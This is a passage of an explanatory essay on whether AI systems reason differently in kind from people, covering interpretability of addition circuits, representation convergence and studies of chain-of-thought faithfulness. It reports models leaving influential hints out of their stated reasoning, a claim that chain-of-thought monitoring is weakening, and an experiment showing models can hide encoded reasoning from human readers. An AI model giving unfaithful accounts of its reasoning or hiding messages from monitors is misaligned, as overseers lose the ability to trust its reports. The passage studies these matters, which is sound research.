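### Unfamiliar but understandable

The network gives the same answers as a person who adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 when the sum is 113 or more, but it uses a different procedure. A machine can therefore solve a problem correctly without solving it the way a person would. This is not a difference in kind, though, because people can learn the network's procedure and carry it out by hand with a table of sines and cosines. Sixteenth-century astronomers used related trigonometric identities to turn multiplication into addition.

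Different networks can solve this problem in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes an alternative that Zhong and colleagues discovered and named the "pizza" algorithm. It uses the point midway between the two numbers on the circle. For example, the midpoint between 7 and 8 o'clock lies in the direction of 7.5, and doubling that gives 15, or 3 o'clock. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings alone can produce a different mechanism. Anyone who says that AI adds differently from people therefore has to specify which network they mean.

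*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same rotation method in a network that adds numbers shown as pictures. Other researchers have found that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles and use these circles for similar calculations.

These successes show that people can understand some strange procedures inside an AI, but not how many. The addition network had only one layer and one task, and nobody has explained a large language model as completely. Researchers can also report full explanations only of procedures they managed to understand, which creates a selection effect.

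### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to search for xeno-representations. They distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, detect it reliably and change it with predictable effects. They have interpreted it when they can also say what it stands for.

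Researchers who locate a representation in a model often also learn what it means. For example, researchers have found a pattern of activity in language models that is associated with refusing requests. The models refused much less often when the researchers removed the pattern, and more often when they added it. The researchers therefore knew both where the pattern was and roughly what it meant. With a xeno-representation, they would know only where it was and what it did.

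Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that avoids its expected ending, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. People could describe all three as "an expectation that turns out to be wrong", but the model might be tracking something more exact that people have no concept for.

Their proposed search comes down to six steps:

1. Look for internal patterns that recur across many inputs, without deciding in advance what they should mean.
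2. Strengthen or suppress a pattern and measure the effect on something definite, such as how often the model refuses or which tool it chooses.
3. Make random changes of the same size, to check that the effect is specific to this pattern.
4. Fix the procedure and repeat it on new data, because a search through many patterns and effects will produce some coincidences.
5. Map how the pattern relates to others, for example which ones it most resembles.
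6. Only then try to say what it means.

This is a sensible procedure, and the controls in steps three and four are essential. But the first five steps show only that a pattern affects how the model works. They would give the same results if the pattern represented a familiar concept that nobody had recognised yet. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a representation with a clear effect may "later turn out to admit an ordinary human interpretation".

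So far they have found no xeno-representation, and all their examples are hypothetical. Some of the examples would not qualify as xeno-representations, such as the "echoid", an imagined feature that makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which is odd but easy to state.

### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model has far more possible internal distinctions than people could describe. They define a property as any set of internal states. A network of three units, each either on or off, has 8 states. Each state can be in a set or out of it, so there are 2⁸, or 256, properties.

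The number of properties grows extremely fast with the number of units. Ten units have 1,024 states and therefore 2^1024 properties. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only enough texts of up to 208 characters to describe about a tenth of these properties. With 20 units, most properties would need a description of more than 200,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. In an idealised network with infinitely many states, some properties have no finite description.

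The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to brains. Ten neurons that either fire or don't fire also have 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, as do ten light switches. The argument would hold just as well if AI thought exactly as people do, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it cannot show a difference between them.

Nearly all of these properties are also arbitrary sets of states that play no part in any computation, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. They want to know which properties a trained model uses, and they write that how those properties relate to the describable ones "remains a question about the trained system".

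A description is also different from a concept. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. Someone can also copy out a long formula without understanding it. So even if a model used a property too complex to write down, people might still learn to recognise it from examples.

### A claim with a deadline

A claim that no human concept matches a feature needs a time limit to be testable, because someone may come up with a matching concept later. One such claim is that 20 named people who study a particular feature for six months will not learn to predict when it is active.

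During the six months, the participants could look at as many examples as they liked, strengthen or suppress the feature, and ask other AI systems for help. They would then take a test, without access to the model, on 200 new inputs, half of which activate the feature. Someone who guessed would usually score between 43% and 57%. The test should include inputs that would mislead anyone who had learned only a rough substitute for the feature. For the imagined feature above, these would be broken expectations that do not activate it.

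The participants would also need control features that do match a human concept, but an unfamiliar one, such as a technical distinction in contract law. The researchers could match the features for difficulty by checking how many examples a simple computer program needs to learn each one.

| Feature under test | Control features | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learn it | Either result | The claim is false for this feature |
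| Participants do not learn it | Participants learn them | The claim survives until the next deadline |
| Participants do not learn it | Participants do not learn them | The test was too hard to be informative |

If the claim survived, other people could try again with more time. If good teams still couldn't work out a feature after five years, but had worked out the controls in a few weeks, that would be substantial evidence for the concept claim. Naming the feature would count as success only if the name helped people predict new cases.

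### What human labels leave out

Researchers who look inside language models mostly report finding familiar concepts, such as truth, sentiment, places and grammatical number. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. A network could represent information in an enormous number of ways, yet almost everything researchers have found so far resembles a human concept.

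Their explanation is that most methods begin with human labels. A common method is the probe, a small program trained to detect a chosen property in a model's internal activity. If researchers train a probe on 1,000 sentences that they have marked as true or false, it may find a pattern that separates the two, but it cannot reveal a distinction that nobody marked. Other methods start from a written description of a personality trait or a fixed list of objects and textures. Some methods find patterns without labels, but researchers still tend to judge those patterns by whether people can name them.

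The many familiar concepts that studies have found in models are therefore weak evidence that models contain little else. They aren't evidence of alien concepts either, because language models learn mainly from human writing, and we would expect even an unbiased method to find many familiar concepts.

Researchers can reduce the bias by starting from the model's behaviour, as Schut and colleagues did when they searched for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. They can also study systems that have learned less from people. In a 2017 experiment by Kottur and colleagues, agents trained to cooperate invented a code that worked almost perfectly but was hard for people to interpret. In another study, agents that began with ordinary language drifted away from it when their rewards depended only on the task. Pierucci and colleagues think that this kind of training could also produce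 xeno-representations. But a code that is hard to interpret may still express familiar ideas, since Kottur's agents were exchanging information about the shapes, colours and styles of simple objects.

### Whether models converge

Researchers can also compare the representations of different models without labelling anything. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on the same representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. If learning about the same world leads all good learners towards one representation, it may lead human brains towards it too, which would make concepts beyond human reach less likely.

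Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia to test whether image models and language models represent the same things similarly. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. The overlap was the fraction of the ten that matched, so two matches gave 0.2. The overlap tended to be larger for more capable language models.

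*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size distorts such comparisons. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 30 layers each allow 900, so larger models can look more alike by chance. Some measures also give higher scores to models that use longer lists of numbers.

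To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled captions produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a global measure, which compares the similarities among all the items. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when they measured the overlap between neighbours instead. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

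Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures. The overlap between image and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, although pairs of models trained on the same type of data continued to agree. With so many pictures to choose from, the two kinds of model can make reasonable matches based on different details. An image model may match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap stopped rising with more recent language models.

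Two later papers disagree about how much these results show. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared the links across models. More capable models shared more links, which suggests that they also converge on large-scale structure, though much less on exact distances.

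Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeated the local result. They also questioned the correction that Gröger and colleagues used. On one family of language models, it turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of individual models, without comparing any two. The fall that Koepke and colleagues reported is also partly due to scale, because the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

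Models therefore agree on many broad similarities, and the dispute is about how much further they agree. This counts somewhat against the idea that each AI system divides up the world in its own incomprehensible way. It is much weaker evidence against a model having a few unfamiliar concepts, because a rarely active feature would hardly change which things the model represents as similar to most items. It also doesn't show that models and people use the same procedures, since two programs can both represent a beagle as similar to a terrier and then use that information quite differently.

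Two models could also converge on the same distinction even if no human had a concept for it, as Pierucci and colleagues point out.

### Comparisons with the human brain

A more direct test compares models with people's brains. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded the magnetic fields from one speaker's brain as they told eight stories, and then from the brains of 22 people who listened to recordings of the stories. When people understand a story, their brain activity partly follows the speaker's. The researchers wanted to know which aspects of meaning explained this.

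Twenty other people rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions, such as movement, time, emotion and cause. Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words. Both sets of ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's, beyond the effects of the sounds. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's but still differed, especially on emotion, social content and whether the words referred to living things.

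These gaps fit the idea that models know less about what people learn through their bodies and social lives. That could be a difference in experience, which more varied training might reduce. These models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

Another limitation here is that Hong and colleagues looked inside the brains but used only the models' ratings, and a model can give human-like ratings without representing words as people do. The ten dimensions are also another example of the bias from human labels, because the researchers chose them in advance. The study could therefore show that models and people rate emotion differently, but not that a model uses an eleventh dimension that people lack.

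High correlations with brain activity can also be easy to obtain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro produced patterns across brain regions that correlated with human scans at about 0.93. The matches often involved regions for vision, movement or other broad parts of the task. The paper warns that such a correlation does not show that a model uses the same cognitive process as a person, let alone a brain-like mechanism. A useful control would test how well a very simple description of each task, such as whether it involves looking at pictures or pressing a button, predicts the same scans.

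## Why human-like explanations do not settle the question

Asking a model how it solved a problem is much easier than tracing the calculations inside it, and current models readily give answers that usually sound like a careful person's. But language models learn to explain things from human writing, including a vast number of worked solutions, proofs and accounts of how people reached decisions, so they tend to explain themselves in human terms whether or not they reasoned that way.

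Suppose a model gives a human-sounding explanation 85% of the time if it thinks differently in kind from humans and 90% of the time if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 divided by 0.90, or about 0.94, so someone who started with a 20% probability that the model thinks differently should lower it only to 19%. An explanation that no person would give is rarer and slightly more informative, and would raise the probability from 20% to 27%.

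A fluent explanation is more persuasive than these numbers justify. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare its effect to seeing faces in clouds. They call it linguistic pareidolia, the impression that a human-like mind is behind any text that resembles what people write. The impression may persist even when readers know that a computer produced the text. Freire and colleagues conclude that it can be much stronger than the evidence, not that it is always wrong.

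### Adding 36 and 59

Even for a simple sum, a model's explanation of its answer can be very different from the process that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

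The researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One roughly estimated the total, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other found only the last digit, using the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights until they produced correct answers, which did not require it to use the textbook method.

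The two calculations were hard to find because a single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network to imitate much of the model's internal activity with 30 million simpler units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers then diagrammed which features had influenced which others on the way to an answer, leaving out minor influences.

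Such a diagram describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume was published in 1960, so the correct year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the feature to work out last digits.

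The example shows that an explanation can be fluent and mathematically correct but wrong about the process, though not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture of the model's process for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those. Other models may also add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by a clock method, like the small network that adds by rotation.

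Claude's method is not different in kind from human methods either. Anyone could learn within minutes to estimate a total and work out its last digit separately, and most adults have also memorised the single-digit sums that Claude uses.

### Justifying an answer and reporting how one found it

Carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95, so Claude's explanation was correct as a justification. It was wrong only as a report of how the model had reached the answer, and faithfulness is a property of such reports rather than of justifications.

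"How did you get that?" can be a request for a report of the method used or for an explanation of why the answer is right. Someone who factored 8051 by trying one prime after another might later notice that it equals 90² − 7² and give that as the explanation, because it is shorter and more interesting. Nobody would call their thinking alien, but a listener who took the explanation as a report would be wrong about the method.

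A readable proof written afterwards also only justifies the result. The expositions of the Riemann proof, for example, would be just as good if Claude had found the argument in an entirely different way.

A chain of thought is more likely than an explanation written afterward to report how the model got its answer, because the model writes it before answering and can use what it has written. If a model writes down an intermediate total and then uses it to finish a sum, the text is part of the calculation. But the text may leave out much of what determined the answer, or justify an answer the model had already reached.

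### Testing chains of thought with hints

To test for such omissions, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the hints systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the others, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

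Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models and 498 questions. Models mentioned a hint that had influenced their answer between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the time, and this rate depended more on the type of model and its training than on its size. It also depended on the classifier used to identify mentions, with three classifiers giving overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 responses. For hints in the form of a user's suggestion, some classifiers agreed barely more than they would by chance.

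Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In an experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. We would not expect such a large difference if the model were generally unable to detect what influenced it. It seems more likely that it had learned to mention some influences and not others.

Final answers are less informative than chains of thought. In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the chains but 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. A more innocent explanation may be that models use the answer to give reasons for thinking something is true, and a user's suggestion is a weak reason.

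Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, removed this ambiguity by telling models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information it depended on. They also measured influence more carefully, counting a suggestion as influential only if a model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but at most once in four attempts without it. Nine of eleven leading models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of them, but also 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5 mini the figures were 71% and 65%, so its acknowledgements were almost useless for identifying which suggestions had influenced it.

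Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to write this line more accurately. The training examples kept each model's own reasoning and answers and changed only the line about what the answer had depended on. In Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of these lines rose from 49%, roughly chance, to 86%, while the accuracy of its answers did not clearly fall. Because a model's reports can become far more accurate without any obvious change in how it solves problems, their accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model thinks like a person.

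*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed details of the situations in which models had to make decisions. When the models gave their reasons, they left out some factors that had changed their decisions and stressed others that had little effect. They named changes to numbers more easily than changes to the surrounding prose, so they may have left out some factors partly because those factors are hard to put into words.

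Some of these failures may come from training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one finding that models settle on answers before writing their reasoning, and another that rewarding a model only for correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. Current commercial models are hard to compare on faithfulness because no leading developer publishes results from a comprehensive set of tests for it, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

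These experiments all show that a chain of thought can be incomplete, but what the models left out was often ordinary. People are swayed by suggestions too. If a model follows a hint without mentioning it, that gives us no reason to think the hidden part of its reasoning was alien.

### Missing and unreadable reasoning

Chains of thought may also be getting less useful as evidence. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring them is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and this supervision may teach them to write their reasoning for an audience. They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They can also do much more than before without writing any reasoning.

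The third cause matters most for understanding how models solve problems. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that they can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. Researchers studying how these models work will therefore have less text to examine, but the lack of text is not evidence about what the process is like. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote nothing before answering 95, and its method still turned out to be easy to understand.

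Some models write out their reasoning in a form that people struggle to read. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to follow. DeepSeek had trained it by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. When the company trained a related model to keep to one language, that model's performance fell slightly. This suggests that mixing languages helped the model somewhat, but not that its reasoning differs in kind from human reasoning, since a bilingual reader can follow a mixture of English and Chinese, and many people's private notes are unreadable to everyone else.

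Text with a hidden code would be a harder case. Young describes an experiment by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text in a way a human reader would miss. Researchers can check for this by rewording each sentence without changing its meaning and letting the model continue from the new version. If the model then does much worse, the original wording probably carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. That information might still be mundane, such as an intermediate total, so researchers would have to decode it before drawing conclusions about the kind of thinking involved.

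Text that looks readable can also mislead. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compares how people interpret a model's written reasoning with how the model uses it. Readers naturally assume that a sentence beginning with "therefore" depends on the one before it, but the model's conclusion may depend on something much earlier or on nothing in the text.

### How well people report their own reasons

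People are often wrong about their own reasons too, so a mismatch between an AI's explanation and its actual process is not evidence that it thinks differently in kind from humans. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the evidence about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% preferred the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

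A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier closely resembles the hint experiments on language models. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually brushed a cord so that it moved. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third of them said that the moving cord had helped, even after persistent questioning.

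Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it. They described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess the participants' reasons. The guesses closely matched the reasons the participants had given, so the participants apparently knew little more about their reasons than an outsider could guess. A language model that explains how it did a sum by describing the textbook method may likewise be inferring how the answer would plausibly have been reached.

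People will even explain choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained their "choice", and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

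Even given these experiments, people may sometimes know their own reasons. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to if they think aloud while solving a problem, but are less reliable when they have to reconstruct their reasons later. By the same logic, a chain of thought might be more faithful than an explanation a model writes after answering. But the comparison is only suggestive, because a developer can reward a model for what it writes in ways that have no close parallel in someone thinking aloud.

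The percentages from these experiments are not directly comparable either, because noticing a swapped photograph is a different task from acknowledging a hint in a multiple-choice test. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and hints, and ask both what their answers depended on.

### Johnson-Laird and Ragni's test

*What Should Replace the Turing Test?* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2023) proposes a three-step test of whether a program reasons as people do, and the test relies partly on the program's account of itself. The first step is to give the program problems on which people's answers differ from those of standard logic. If its answers resemble people's, the second step is to ask it to explain its reasoning. The third is to examine its source code.

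Johnson-Laird and Ragni's main example is whether "Ann is intelligent" implies "Ann is intelligent or she is rich, or both". In standard logic it does, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is, but they say that people reject the inference. If a program also rejects it, the tester asks why. Johnson-Laird and Ragni regard the answer "Nothing in the premise supports the possibility that Ann is rich" as a sign of human-like reasoning.

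For a language model, this second step adds very little. The model could have learned a sensible justification from textbooks, or from Johnson-Laird and Ragni's own paper, without using it to reach its verdict. A person might also reject the inference because it sounds odd and think of the reason only when asked. The step would have been more informative for older programs that had no store of human explanations to imitate, because they could have given such an answer only if someone had built in a way to generate it.

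The first step is a reasonable comparison of behaviour, but people differ from one another, and a model can learn human answers from human text. The test therefore depends mostly on the third step. Johnson-Laird and Ragni would count it as decisive if the source code contained the main components of programs known to simulate human reasoning, such as one system for quick intuitive inferences and another for slower deliberation. The verdict then depends on their theory of how people reason, and they acknowledge that the mechanisms of reasoning are controversial.

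The source code of a language model also reveals little about how it reasons, because the model's procedures are in the numbers that training produced. Johnson-Laird and Ragni accept that for such systems the result of the third step would be "equivocal" until another algorithm can explain how the program reasons. Methods like the one Lindsey and colleagues used begin to provide such explanations, but they work on only some prompts.

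The second step would be more useful if the tester also checked whether the model's stated reason predicts what it does. If a model rejects the inference about Ann because nothing supports the possibility that she is rich, then adding "Ann may well be rich" should make it more willing to accept the conclusion, but adding "Ann may well be tall" should not. The tester could try both changes without asking the model for any further explanation.

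### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave each model a case to judge, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease, and recorded its answer and explanation. Another model then predicted the first model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.

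The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about what the models would do, but provided less than half of the possible improvement.

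Mayne and colleagues also used a control like Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers. They asked other models that had given the same answer to explain it. A model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than the other models' explanations did, even when the other models were more capable. So the model's explanations were more than plausible guesses that anyone could have made.

Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five of the predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Each model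 answered each case only once, so some reversals may be chance. Repeating both versions would show whether the principle had any influence.

Developers can also train models to pass such checks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to questions with planted hints. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained to explain itself described its own current behaviour better than a second model trained to explain the first one did.

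Predicting answers on changed inputs mainly shows which factors affect a model's answers, and two different procedures can depend on the same factors. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 would perfectly predict its answers to other sums as long as those answers were correct. A researcher would have to look at mistakes to tell carrying from estimating. The table shows the most likely errors with each method, assuming the last digit is correct.

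| Sum | Correct answer | Slip when carrying | Slip when estimating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85, from forgetting the 1 | 85 or 105 |
| 32 + 43 | 75 | None of this kind, as there is nothing to carry | 65 or 85 |

An answer of 85 to the first sum would fit both methods, but repeated errors of ten on sums like the second would be evidence of estimating. If a model never makes such mistakes, researchers would have to intervene in its internal processing, suppressing the step described in its explanation and checking whether the answer changes.

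Lindsey and colleagues did this with a medical question. They described a pregnant woman with a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and high blood pressure, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision and explained that she probably had pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. In this case, the diagnosis in the explanation was also a step in reaching the answer.
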